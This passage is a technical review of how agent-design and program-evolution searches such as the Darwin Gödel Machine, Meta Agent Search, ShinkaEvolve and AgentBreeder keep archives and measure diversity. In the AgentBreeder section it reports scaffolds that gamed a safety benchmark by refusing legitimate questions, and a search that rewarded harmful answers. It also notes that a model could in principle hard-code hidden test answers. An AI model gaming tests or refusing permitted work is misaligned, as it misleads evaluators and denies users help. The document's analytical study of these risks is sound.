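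Go-Explore, an algorithm for exploring environments such as video games, keeps an archive of situations within a task rather than an archive of designs. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that Go-Explore stores interestingly different points it has reached, returns to one of them, explores from there and stores any new points it finds. This way, it doesn't have to rediscover the way to a promising place before exploring further. Because its archive holds situations, Go-Explore supports the idea of returning to earlier progress more than the idea that a weak design can be developed into a strong one.

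In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure stepping stones instead of picking them out by eye. They represented each search as a network of solutions and looked for solutions that lay on many of the paths between others. In a robot navigation task, the evidence for stepping stones was clearer in MAP-Elites than in an ordinary genetic algorithm. It was clearest when the robots' controllers had more "direct" and "local" representations, which roughly means that a small change to a controller's description makes a small change to the controller itself.

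### Diversity without an archive

The 2024 theory paper lists many experiments, including some on virtual creatures and soft robots, in which quality-diversity search found a better single design than a search for performance alone. Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, argue that this comparison is unfair because a single score loses information by adding together different achievements, while a quality-diversity algorithm uses extra measurements of behaviour. They say quality-diversity search should instead be compared with a search that pursues several objectives at once.

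Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, ran such a comparison. They split each objective into parts and chose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, this method puts the parts in a random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A candidate that does poorly overall can therefore become a parent by being the best on one part.

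One task was the knight's tour, in which a knight must visit each of the 64 squares on a chessboard exactly once. The task is deceptive because a tour that covers 63 squares may look nothing like one that covers all 64. With the board divided into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites with the same number of tests. Lexicase selection also solved a deceptive maze faster. MAP-Elites generally explored better when the task was to reach as many places as possible using little energy.

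Lexicase selection bred only from its current population, so these results are evidence against the need for an archive. They are weaker evidence against diversity, since earlier work had found that lexicase selection keeps a population varied. The comparison on the knight's tour was also slightly unfair to MAP-Elites. Its grid recorded only the square where the knight finished, which gives very little information about the route, and every search filled the whole grid anyway.

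This matters for agents because a benchmark score already adds up results on separate tasks. An agent that solves only a few tasks, including some that no other agent can solve, could become a parent under lexicase selection without any behaviour descriptor. An archive of agents should therefore have to beat lexicase selection as well as a search that always builds on the top scorer.

### When the argument fails

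Novelty is a poor guide when it is too easy to achieve. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so a robot could reach new places by driving off into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) makes the more general point that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort on regions that will never lead to anything good.

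Novelty search can work well even with many measurements. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments, which gives 400 numbers, novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as with fewer measurements. They also point out that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than novelty search in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100. For such cases, they suggest searching for novelty only among candidates that meet some minimal criterion.

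A poor choice of descriptor can also make the search fail. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) notes that if the measure of diversity has nothing to do with the desired behaviour, the search also needs some pressure towards quality. When Lehman and Stanley used distance from the goal as the descriptor, two robots on opposite sides of a wall counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, and the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into just four squares did much less harm, because robots in distant parts of the maze still counted as different.

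If the objective is not deceptive, keeping weak designs is mostly a waste of effort. Woolley and Stanley gave their algorithm the correct network structure for the simplest picture and left it only five numbers to adjust. With the same similarity score that failed on the skull, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. Lehman and Stanley recommend using an objective to fine-tune a rough solution found by novelty search, and warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". In an interview with Gradient Flow, Stanley says that pursuing an objective is sometimes rational, but that it hinders one class of discoveries.

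It is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is deceptive. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Under that definition, deception cannot explain why a search failed, because the failure is what makes the problem deceptive. Lehman and Stanley also cite some researchers who think the importance of deception is exaggerated and one who thinks every challenging problem has some of it.

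Keeping diverse designs also takes many tests. Mouret (2018) acknowledges this about MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. This was tolerable for simulated robots and tiny networks, which take little compute to test. Novelty search took about 35,000 tests on average to solve the hard maze. That many tests of coding agents would cost over $12 million at the roughly $350 that Zhang and colleagues paid to test each one.

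### What an agent design search would need

One requirement is that the search can return to an earlier design exactly as it was. This is easy with agents because an agent's scaffold is a set of files that anyone can copy.

The search problem must also be deceptive, meaning that some good agents are easier to reach through worse ones than by improving the current best. Noisy scores make this difficult to establish. Mouret and Clune knew each network's score exactly because they tested it on all 256 possible images, but an agent that scores 17% on 60 tasks may really be as good as one that scores 20%. In that case, keeping both protects against choosing the wrong one, but this benefit doesn't depend on stepping stones. To show that a weak ancestor was a stepping stone, researchers would need to test it on enough tasks to confirm that it was weak. They would also need to restart the search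 several times from the stronger agents available at the time and find that it seldom reached an equally good descendant.

An archive helps only if the differences it preserves are relevant to later improvements. Programs are more like the open maze than the enclosed one, because there are endless ways to rewrite an agent without changing how well it solves problems. An archive that stores every variant keeps the useful ones, but the search then has to find them again. Suppose an archive holds 100 agents and the search picks one parent at random in each of 80 rounds. The chance that it never picks a particular agent is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. With so few rounds, the search could easily miss a stepping stone unless the parent selection rule favours it.

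Finally, the argument for keeping diverse designs applies less broadly when a language model edits the code than when mutations are random. Suppose an improvement needs two changes to the code, each harmful without the other, and a random mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each change. Both would appear together about once in a million attempts, so in practice the search must keep a design that has only one of them. A language model that has read about the technique can make both changes in a single edit, so the search doesn't need the intermediate design. Stepping stones therefore matter less for improvements that programmers already know about, and most for improvements that the model cannot foresee.

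But an archive can only contain what the model proposes, and a model tends to favor some kinds of design over others. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) used language models to write programs for the game Core War and stored them in a MAP-Elites grid. With the same total number of model calls, a single model filled 63.0% of the cells, four copies of one model filled 59.0%, and four different models filled 80.6%. Using different models, rather than more copies of one, filled many of the cells that a single model missed. This evidence comes from one game, and filling more cells does not necessarily lead to a better program. If coding agents behave similarly, a search that uses one model for every edit may benefit more from a second model than from a larger archive.

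## How do agent design searches actually use their archives?

Meta Agent Search, published in 2024, shows its archive to the model that writes the next agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which followed in 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, instead picks one agent from its archive and has it rewrite its own code. Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both.

### One round of Meta Agent Search

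*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a search in which each agent is a single Python function. The function receives a task, calls a foundation model one or more times and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies the basics, such as sending a prompt to the model. The meta agent that writes these functions is GPT-4, and it never changes. The agents it writes run on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

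One of the test domains was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid pattern turns into another. The archive began with five agents designed by people. One reasons step by step, for example, and another stages a debate between several copies of the model. Each round then went as follows:

1. The meta agent receives a prompt containing the framework's code, examples of common mistakes and the archive. The prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" that maximise the score.
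2. The meta agent writes out its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.
3. It reviews the proposal twice. The first review compares the agent with those in the archive and replaces it if it isn't interesting enough. The second checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
4. The search runs the agent on 20 puzzles, five times each. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and has up to five attempts at a repair.
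5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, however low.

The ARC search ran for 25 rounds and cost about $500, including the final evaluation. Searches on reading, maths and other question sets ran for 30 rounds and cost about $300 each.

The meta agent in this loop can imitate one archived agent, combine several or ignore them all, since no separate step chooses a parent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes such searches in a general form, where a function selects part of the archive as context and the meta agent uses it to write the next agent. Selecting this context takes the place of selecting a parent.

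Hu and colleagues trace the best ARC agent, which uses elaborate feedback to refine its answers, to three earlier designs. Diverse feedback appeared in round 5, expert judges of traits such as simplicity in round 11, and simulated human feedback in round 12. None of these ideas scored well at first. They are stepping stones only in a loose sense, because the final agent uses the ideas but may not have been built from the earlier programs. It is also hard to know how much the archive contributed, since GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of expert reviewers and the model might have proposed them anyway.

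Archived designs can also lead the meta agent to worse designs. When Hu and colleagues started the maths search with an empty archive, the best agent scored 67.5%, compared with 53.4% when the archive started with human designs. They suggest that the lack of examples led to broader exploration. In reading comprehension, the empty start did worse, with 73.9 points against 79.4, and in the other two domains the difference was small. Their error margins cover only the test results, so repeating the searches might have given a different pattern.

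### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a complete code repository, and it produces children by modifying its own code. The search discards any child that can no longer edit code, because it would be useless as a parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the 80 children could still edit code, so about 41 entered the archive.

The rule for keeping a child is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that ignores everything else about the child. Zhang and colleagues say their Darwinian model keeps a new entity if it is "interestingly new", but their algorithm never checks for this.

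They publish the code changes behind some of their agents, so it is possible to follow a real modification through a round:

1. The search draws a parent from the archive. On SWE-bench it drew two at a time and on Polyglot four, and it processed them in parallel.
2. OpenAI's o1 model receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted repair and the results of the hidden tests. It writes up one general improvement in the style of a request to a software project.
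3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. In this case, the parent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It replaced that command with one that finds an exact passage and substitutes another, and that returns an error if the passage is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new command.
4. The search tests the child in stages, starting with 10 benchmark tasks, and stores it with its score if it can still edit code.

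Polyglot had a stricter first stage. An agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks before it attempted the larger set of 50. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average has a 63% chance of missing that threshold. If it misses, the search has only 10 results for estimating its success rate.

The material for o1 includes the hidden tests, so o1 could in principle suggest a change that hard-codes the answers. The prompt forbids improvements specific to one project, and Zhang and colleagues found no such cheating when they inspected the logs and modifications. The prompt also contains design advice, such as to prefer general-purpose tools and to avoid workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. This advice probably prevents many bad child agents, but it also pushes every branch towards the same kind of agent.

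In the Darwin Gödel Machine, neither o1 nor the parent sees any other agent in the archive. Each child has exactly one parent, so the archive forms a tree, and a good editing tool invented on one branch has to be reinvented before agents on other branches can use it. Meta Agent Search can combine ideas from anywhere in its archive, but GPT-4 writes each agent afresh as one short function, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can build up a large program over many rounds.

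An agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the foundation model, the benchmark, or the rules for entering the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the two rules fixed because their budget was limited. They estimate that evolving these rules too could take exponentially more computing power to reach the same improvements. Zhou (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* that a later system, HyperAgents, makes higher-level mechanisms of this kind editable.

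### The parent selection formula

Every agent in the archive has a weight that depends on its score, α, and its number of working children, n:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The score is a fraction, so 50% is 0.5. An agent's chance of selection in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The search leaves out agents with a perfect score because they have no room to improve.

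The score enters the formula through an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for very weak agents, reaches 0.5 at a score of 50% and approaches 1 for very strong agents. The other part of the formula divides the weight by 2 after one working child and by 5 after four.

| Score | No working children | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
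| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 1/(1 + e²) × 1 ≈ 0.119, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. If it then has one working child, its weight falls to 0.060 and the stronger agent becomes more likely to be chosen.

An agent's chance of being selected rises more than proportionally with its score, although Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship as "roughly proportional." Among agents with the same number of children, one that scores 40% has 5.7 times the selection weight of one that scores 20%. This steepness also magnifies the effect of luck. On 60 tasks, the standard error of a 30% score is about 6 points, and an agent that scores 36% by chance gets about two-thirds more weight than it would at 30%.

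Every agent keeps some chance of selection, which is why Zhang and colleagues say that any path remains feasible given enough computing power. In a short run, that chance may be too small to matter. Suppose an archive holds 40 agents. One scores 20% and has no children, and the other 39 have an average weight of 0.1. The weak agent has about a 1.2% chance of being selected in each draw. If the weights stayed the same for the next 40 draws, it would have a 62% chance of never being selected as a parent.

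Because the search counts only working children, an agent's weight never falls if all of its children lose the ability to edit code, and the search may keep returning to it. Returning to it is useful if the failures were bad luck, but wasteful if something in the agent's code makes it hard to modify.

### How much of the theory carries over?

*GAE* (2026) gives a common measure of success for a MAP-Elites archive, the sum of the scores in all the filled cells of its grid:

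QD-score = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₘ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the designs in the m filled cells and f is the score. A search can raise the total by filling an empty cell or by improving the design in a filled one, so the measure combines variety with quality. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no equivalent measure because it has no cells, and adding up the scores of all its agents would reward duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many children an agent has, not on how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent with a 50% score and four children has a fifth child that behaves identically and also scores 50%. The parent's weight falls to 0.083, while the new child enters the archive with a weight of 0.5. Novelty search would give the child little credit because an agent with the same behaviour already exists. MAP-Elites would discard it because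 it doesn't score higher than the agent already in its cell.

Without cells, the search also tends to spend more of its effort on designs that have many variants. In an archive of 40 agents with equal scores and equal numbers of children, 35 might be minor variants of one design and the other five might each have a different design. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose one of the 35 variants in 87.5% of draws. A MAP-Elites search whose grid put the six designs in separate cells would keep one agent of each and choose the common design in about 17% of draws.

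The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to any earlier design, and it protects weak designs from deletion more thoroughly than MAP-Elites does. But it puts no pressure on designs to be different. Its agents also all compete with one another to become parents, regardless of kind, so a weak but unusual design stays in the archive but is seldom chosen as a parent. The experiments on mazes and walking robots therefore only partly support this archive, because the searches that succeeded there measured how designs differed.

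Zhang and colleagues say that Go-Explore inspired their selection rule. Go-Explore groups similar situations together and favours those it has seldom visited, so its visit counts do reflect a kind of novelty. The closest precedent for Meta Agent Search is Picbreeder, with GPT-4 in place of the website's visitors, so the value of the archive depends on GPT-4's judgment.

There are two practical reasons to do without cells. First, when tests are noisy, local competition can favour the wrong agent. If an agent that truly solves 30% of tasks happens to score 40%, it may keep its cell against better rivals for the rest of the run. An archive that deletes nothing avoids this, although the lucky agent still gets too many children. Second, a grid would make little difference to what survives when the archive is this small. If a grid had 100 cells and the search produced only 41 working agents, many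 of those agents would have a cell to themselves and face no competition.

The researchers say they keep archives mostly to avoid getting stuck. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, that would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues rely on test results instead, which may lead the search to a design that no small change improves. The archive lets the search return to earlier designs. It also allows several attempts at the same idea, since one version of an editing tool may work much better than another. This is a good reason to keep the parent after a failed attempt, but it doesn't require a diverse archive. Zhang and colleagues present their process as one of many possible versions and suggest keeping only the most interesting agents in future work. Hu and colleagues likewise call their search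 algorithm "relatively simple" and suggest adding ideas from quality-diversity search.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) justify doing without explicit measures of diversity in *ShinkaEvolve* by arguing that language models can use what they have learned to generate creative solutions that still make sense. This may be enough when the model's proposals are varied. But in the Core War experiment, a mixture of models filled many cells that a single model left empty, so a search that relies on one model for variety may miss whole kinds of design.

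### Archives in program-evolution systems

Several related systems evolve a program that solves one particular problem, such as packing circles into a square. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific discovery (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that the AlphaEvolve paper says little about the system's archive beyond that it was inspired by MAP-Elites and the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

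AlphaEvolve's language model modifies some of the better-performing programs in the current population, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used the system. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct programs with top-ranked scores return to the database, and that the system maintains diversity using features such as program length and code complexity. By this description, AlphaEvolve is more selective about what it keeps than Meta Agent Search or the Darwin Gödel Machine.

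OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, has a separate MAP-Elites grid for each island, divided into cells where designs compete locally. The grid's axes are usually complexity and diversity. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses the same kind of grid and measures complexity by code length and diversity by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another.

These measurements describe a program's text, not what it does. Renaming every variable could move a program to a new cell even though it behaves the same, and a program could stay in its cell after a one-character change that completely alters its behaviour. This is still MAP-Elites, because Mouret and Clune allowed features of the design itself, such as a robot's height. But height affects how a robot walks, whereas a program's length may have little to do with how it works. Even so, *CodeEvolve* (2025)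 found that a grid helped on its problems.

Accounts differ on how OpenEvolve uses its grid. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes drawing each parent at random from it. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes a version in which the grid doesn't affect parent selection and only supplies "inspiration programs", extra examples that the language model sees alongside the parent. DeepEvolve, from *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), also selects parents and examples separately. It takes the best algorithm on an island as the parent 70% of the time and shows the model five others from an archive of 10. In the last two systems, as in Meta Agent Search, diversity affects what the model reads more than which program it modifies.

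Lange and colleagues applied ShinkaEvolve to agent design search by evolving scaffolds for competition maths problems, allowing at most 10 model calls per problem. The best scaffold used seven: three to draft solutions, three to criticise them and one to combine the results.

One of its parent selection rules adapts the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula by replacing the fixed midpoint of 50% with the median score in the population. This matters most when all the scores are low. For example, under the original formula, three childless agents that score 10%, 20% and 30% are chosen with probabilities of 10%, 26% and 65%. With the midpoint at their median of 20% and the same steepness, the probabilities are 18%, 33% and 49%, so the weaker agents are chosen more often.

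ShinkaEvolve also checks proposed programs for novelty before testing them. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those of earlier programs on the same island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. This check would catch many of the duplicates that the Darwin Gödel Machine stores, but it still compares code instead of behaviour. ShinkaEvolve's archive also has a fixed size, so old programs are eventually removed.

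Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement, which evolves scaffolds for playing text-based games, leaves more of these decisions to the language model, including which parents to select and which candidates count as diverse. Its archive is a graph of earlier versions with their scores and notes on how they are related. The model picks a version to resume from, explains the choice, and states what improvement it expects and what result would prove that expectation wrong. It then keeps several of the resulting candidates, aiming for different directions instead of only the top score.

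| System | What it stores | What it keeps | How it chooses parents | Is behaviour measured, beyond the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Designs of any kind | The best in each cell | At random from filled cells | Yes, if the chosen features describe behaviour |
| Meta Agent Search | Agents written as single functions | Every agent | No parent; the model sees the archive | No; the model judges novelty from the code |
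| Darwin Gödel Machine | Complete coding agents | Every agent that can still edit code | By score and number of working children | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Top-ranked correct programs | From the better performers | No, in users' accounts; length and complexity of code |
| OpenEvolve | Programs | The best in each cell on each island, plus a list of top scorers | From the grid or the top scorers, depending on the version | Not with the usual features |
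| ShinkaEvolve | Programs, including scaffolds | A fixed number | By rank, or by score and number of children | No; similarity of code |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Versions of a scaffold | Several candidates per round | The model picks an earlier version | No fixed measure; the model judges |

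## How can one tell whether two agents behave differently?

Lehman and Stanley could describe a robot's behaviour in a maze with two numbers, the coordinates of its final position. An agent's behaviour is much harder to summarise. In one SWE-bench search from *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the record of a successful attempt averaged about 215,000 characters.

Comparing two agents' code does not reliably show whether they behave differently. As with the programs in OpenEvolve's grid, different code can behave identically, and a small edit can change behaviour greatly. In an agent, that edit may be a single line of a prompt, such as "do not submit until the project's tests pass". No general procedure can decide from the code alone whether two programs behave alike, and an agent's behaviour also depends on the model it calls. A search therefore has to rely on a descriptor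 that captures only part of the behaviour.

### Code structure and embeddings

The descriptors that need the least computation measure the code without running it, such as the number of lines or the number of nodes in the syntax tree, a parser's breakdown of a program into statements and expressions. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which searches over programs written by language models, also uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a program's branches and loops. It also sorts programs into iterative, recursive, functional and library-based types, using a classifier that was right on 93.5% of 200 samples checked by hand.

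These measurements come out the same every time, and renaming variables doesn't change the node count. But much of an agent's behaviour comes from its prompts, and a syntax tree usually treats a whole prompt as one node, so someone could rewrite every prompt without changing the count.

ShinkaEvolve screens out near-copies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so they reflect what prompts mean. Two agents that stage debates would probably have similar embeddings even if their code shared few lines. But names and comments also affect an embedding, while one decisive line in a long file may hardly change it.

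Guo and colleagues combine both kinds of descriptor, an embedding and structural measurements. They reduce the embedding from 768 numbers to two, using a projection that they fit to 1,000 sample texts and then keep fixed so that positions are comparable between runs. On 164 programming problems, the embedding and the structural measurements shared only about 8% of their information, so an archive could look varied by one measure but uniform by the other.

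### Which tasks an agent solves

Another descriptor is the list of tasks that an agent passes (1) and fails (0). Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, use such lists to choose parents in a search for coding agents. They calculate the distance between agents i and j as one minus the cosine similarity of their lists:

d(i, j) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ × ‖zⱼ‖)

Here zᵢ · zⱼ is the number of tasks both agents solve, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the number that agent i solves. As in novelty search, an agent's novelty is its average distance to its nearest neighbours, here the nearest four. The search multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty and takes the two highest scorers as parents.

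Hamming distance is a simpler alternative that counts the tasks on which two agents get different results. An invented example with three agents and six tasks shows how much the choice matters:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that Y and Z both improve and solve tasks 3 to 6, but still disagree on tasks 1 and 2.

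| Pair | Hamming distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, or X and Z | 5 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Y and Z | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Y and Z after improving | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.20 |

Cosine similarity ignores tasks that both agents fail, so the same number of disagreements puts weak agents further apart than strong ones. Y and Z fail four of the same tasks, yet their cosine distance is 1.00, the largest possible, and each is closer to X, which solves every task, than to the other. After Y and Z improve, they still disagree on the same two tasks, but their distance falls to 0.20.

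Cosine similarity makes strong agents look more alike than weak ones, and adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias. Suppose two agents each solve a share p of the tasks, and their successes are independent. They will have about p² of the tasks in common among those they solve, so their cosine similarity will be about p²/p, or p. That is 0.9 for two agents that solve 90% of the tasks and 0.1 for two that solve 10%. Hamming distance, the share of tasks on which the agents differ, is about 2p(1 − p), or 18% in both cases. It therefore treats these strong and weak agents equally, but it has its own bias, because it rises to 50% for agents that solve half the tasks.

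Weng and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying novelty by the success rate, so an agent that solves nothing scores zero. But the bias can still affect which agents become parents. An agent whose successes are unrelated to those of equally strong neighbours scores 0.6 × √0.4 ≈ 0.38 with a success rate of 60%, but only 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.28 with a success rate of 90%. A fairer measure would compare each distance with the distance expected from the two agents' success rates alone. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* notes the same bias in its cosine measurements of similarity between designed agents, and reports similar trends with Hamming distance.

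Both distances also leave out how an agent fails. Yan and colleagues compared 17 agents' records on one Django problem. Six agents solved it, ten submitted no repair, and one changed only the tests. A pass/fail list scores all eleven failures as zero, although an agent that submits nothing needs a different improvement from one that edits the wrong files.

### Noise between runs

The same agent can also behave differently from one run to the next. Yan and colleagues took the best agent from a search that used Weng and colleagues' method and ran it five times on the same 60 Polyglot tasks. On average it solved 92.0% of them. It solved 51 tasks in every run and the other nine in only some.

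The variation between runs of the same agent gives a rough minimum for a meaningful difference between two agents. Five runs can be paired in ten ways. A task that the agent solved in one or four of the runs has different results in four of those pairs, and a task that it solved in two or three runs has different results in six. With nine tasks that the agent solved in only some of its runs, two runs differ on average by 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 tasks. If two agents of similar strength differ on five of the 60 tasks after one run each, the difference may come entirely from this variation.

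The same noise complicates one of Yan and colleagues' main arguments. They compare the best agent's score with the population's "coverage", the share of tasks that at least one agent solved, and take a gap between the two as a sign that useful abilities are scattered across the population. In the Polyglot search that produced this agent, coverage was 100% and the agent scored 90%. But five runs of this agent alone also covered all 60 tasks, so the gap could have appeared even if every agent had the same abilities.

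Running each agent several times would separate real differences from noise, but it would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to test an agent on 60 tasks. At that rate, five runs of each of the roughly 41 working agents in their SWE-bench archive would cost about $72,000, more than three times the cost of the whole search.

### Tool calls, cost and a model's judgement

A descriptor can also record the steps an agent takes to reach its answer. For a coding agent, it could record the share of steps spent searching, editing and running tests, or how often one kind of step follows another. Donaghy and Rastogi used descriptors of this kind for Core War programs. One axis of their grid was the share of memory that a program touched during a battle, and the other was the length of its code multiplied by how long it survived.

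Counts of tool calls would distinguish an agent that tests its repairs from one that submits its first draft, but they can also exaggerate small differences. If one agent has a single tool that finds and opens a file, and another needs two, their counts will differ although they work in the same way. Run length can mislead too, because an agent can seem more thorough just by failing more often. In Yan and colleagues' SWE-bench search with the older method, failed attempts averaged 354,000 characters and successful ones 215,000. Comparing agents only on tasks that both solve would reduce this problem.

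Cost per task, in tokens or dollars, is easy to record and useful, since users may want both the best cheap agent and the best expensive one. But it is a poor guide to an agent's method, because one agent might use its budget to draft five repairs while another uses the same budget to read the whole project. Cost also rises when an agent struggles, and cost in dollars changes whenever the model's price does.

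A language model can judge qualities that are hard to count. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024) used one in a version of MAP-Elites for creative writing. To place an opinion piece on the grid, they asked the model whether the piece was positive or negative in sentiment, and used the probabilities of the two answers as a position on an axis. They made the cells narrower towards the ends of the axis because equal steps in the model's output did not match equal changes in the text.

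In a test with six human readers, the model chose the same category as a reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. However, the method was sensitive to wording. For one set of stories, adding worked examples to the model's prompt reduced agreement from 80% to between 50% and 67%. The model's quality scores also stopped tracking human ratings among the texts it scored highest, so a search could keep raising the score without improving the writing. Embeddings did worse as a judge, and the texts they scored highest ended up closely resembling the phrase that defined the topic.

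A judge could read an agent's log and estimate whether the agent formed a theory of the fault before editing anything. Such an estimate is closer to what researchers mean by behaviour than any count. But the evidence for this method comes from judging stories and opinion pieces, and a log of 215,000 characters may be much harder to judge.

Another option is to learn the descriptor from data, as Guo and colleagues do with their two-number projection. They cite earlier work that inferred a measure of diversity from people's judgements of which outputs are similar. A learned descriptor can pick up differences nobody thought to list, but it can also pick up ones irrelevant to the task, and its axes may be hard to interpret.

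### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) runs a quality-diversity search over scaffolds that make several copies of a model work together. Like Meta Agent Search, it has a language model write each scaffold in Python, but it also measures how designs differ and adds safety as a second objective.

The descriptor is an embedding of the scaffold's name and code, reduced to 12 numbers. In each generation, a clustering algorithm regroups the whole population using a distance threshold of 0.7. A much lower threshold would put nearly every scaffold in its own group, where it faces no competition, while a much higher one would leave a few large groups and less variety.

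Parents come from each group's Pareto front, which contains every scaffold for which no other member of the group is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. A scaffold with 70% capability and 40% safety can be on the front together with one that has 60% capability and 80% safety. A scaffold with 60% capability and 40% safety would be excluded, because the first is equally safe and more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then modifies one parent or combines two. For a modification, it receives a random instruction from a list, such as to add an agent with a new role or an agent that oversees ethics.

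The main experiment consisted of three searches, each starting from seven human-designed scaffolds and adding ten new ones in each of 20 generations. Each search measured capability on questions from DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA (graduate-level science). To measure safety, the searches had scaffolds answer prompts written to draw out harmful responses, and a model judged the answers against principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. The table compares the safest starting scaffold with the one Rosser and Foerster chose as the best overall from each search.

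| Questions | Capability, before → after | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 85.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU | 79.2 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 85.2 → 76.0 |
| GPQA | 30.8 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 85.2 → 86.8 |

Safety rose by 79.4% on average, but it roughly doubled in two searches and rose by only a fifth in the third. Rosser and Foerster say that capability stayed the same or improved, but on DROP it fell by more than sampling error would usually explain. The best starting scaffold on DROP had scored 78.0.

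The helpfulness test was added because some scaffolds gamed the safety test. One scored 95.2% on safety by refusing questions outside its field, but only 49.6% on helpfulness. Searching for diversity also carries this risk, because a search that rewards unusual behaviour could fill its archive with agents that avoid the task in unusual ways.

In a "red" version, the search rewarded harmful answers along with capability. After ten generations, the worst scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. The evidence is weak, since each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points. The red search's most capable scaffold was also safer than any starting scaffold, giving unsafe answers 26.0% of the time.

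A version that rewarded capability alone scored slightly higher than scaffolds from Meta Agent Search on all three question sets, but by less than the margins of error. None of the three experiments removed the clusters, so they don't show whether grouping by embedding helped. A later system, *Harmony Harness* (2026), also treats safety as a separate objective when it searches over whole scaffolds.

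### A grid for reinforcement-learning interfaces

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) used a grid with explicit cells to search for a different kind of program. Their search, called LIMEN, writes the two programs that set up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One program determines what information the learner receives, and the other calculates its rewards.

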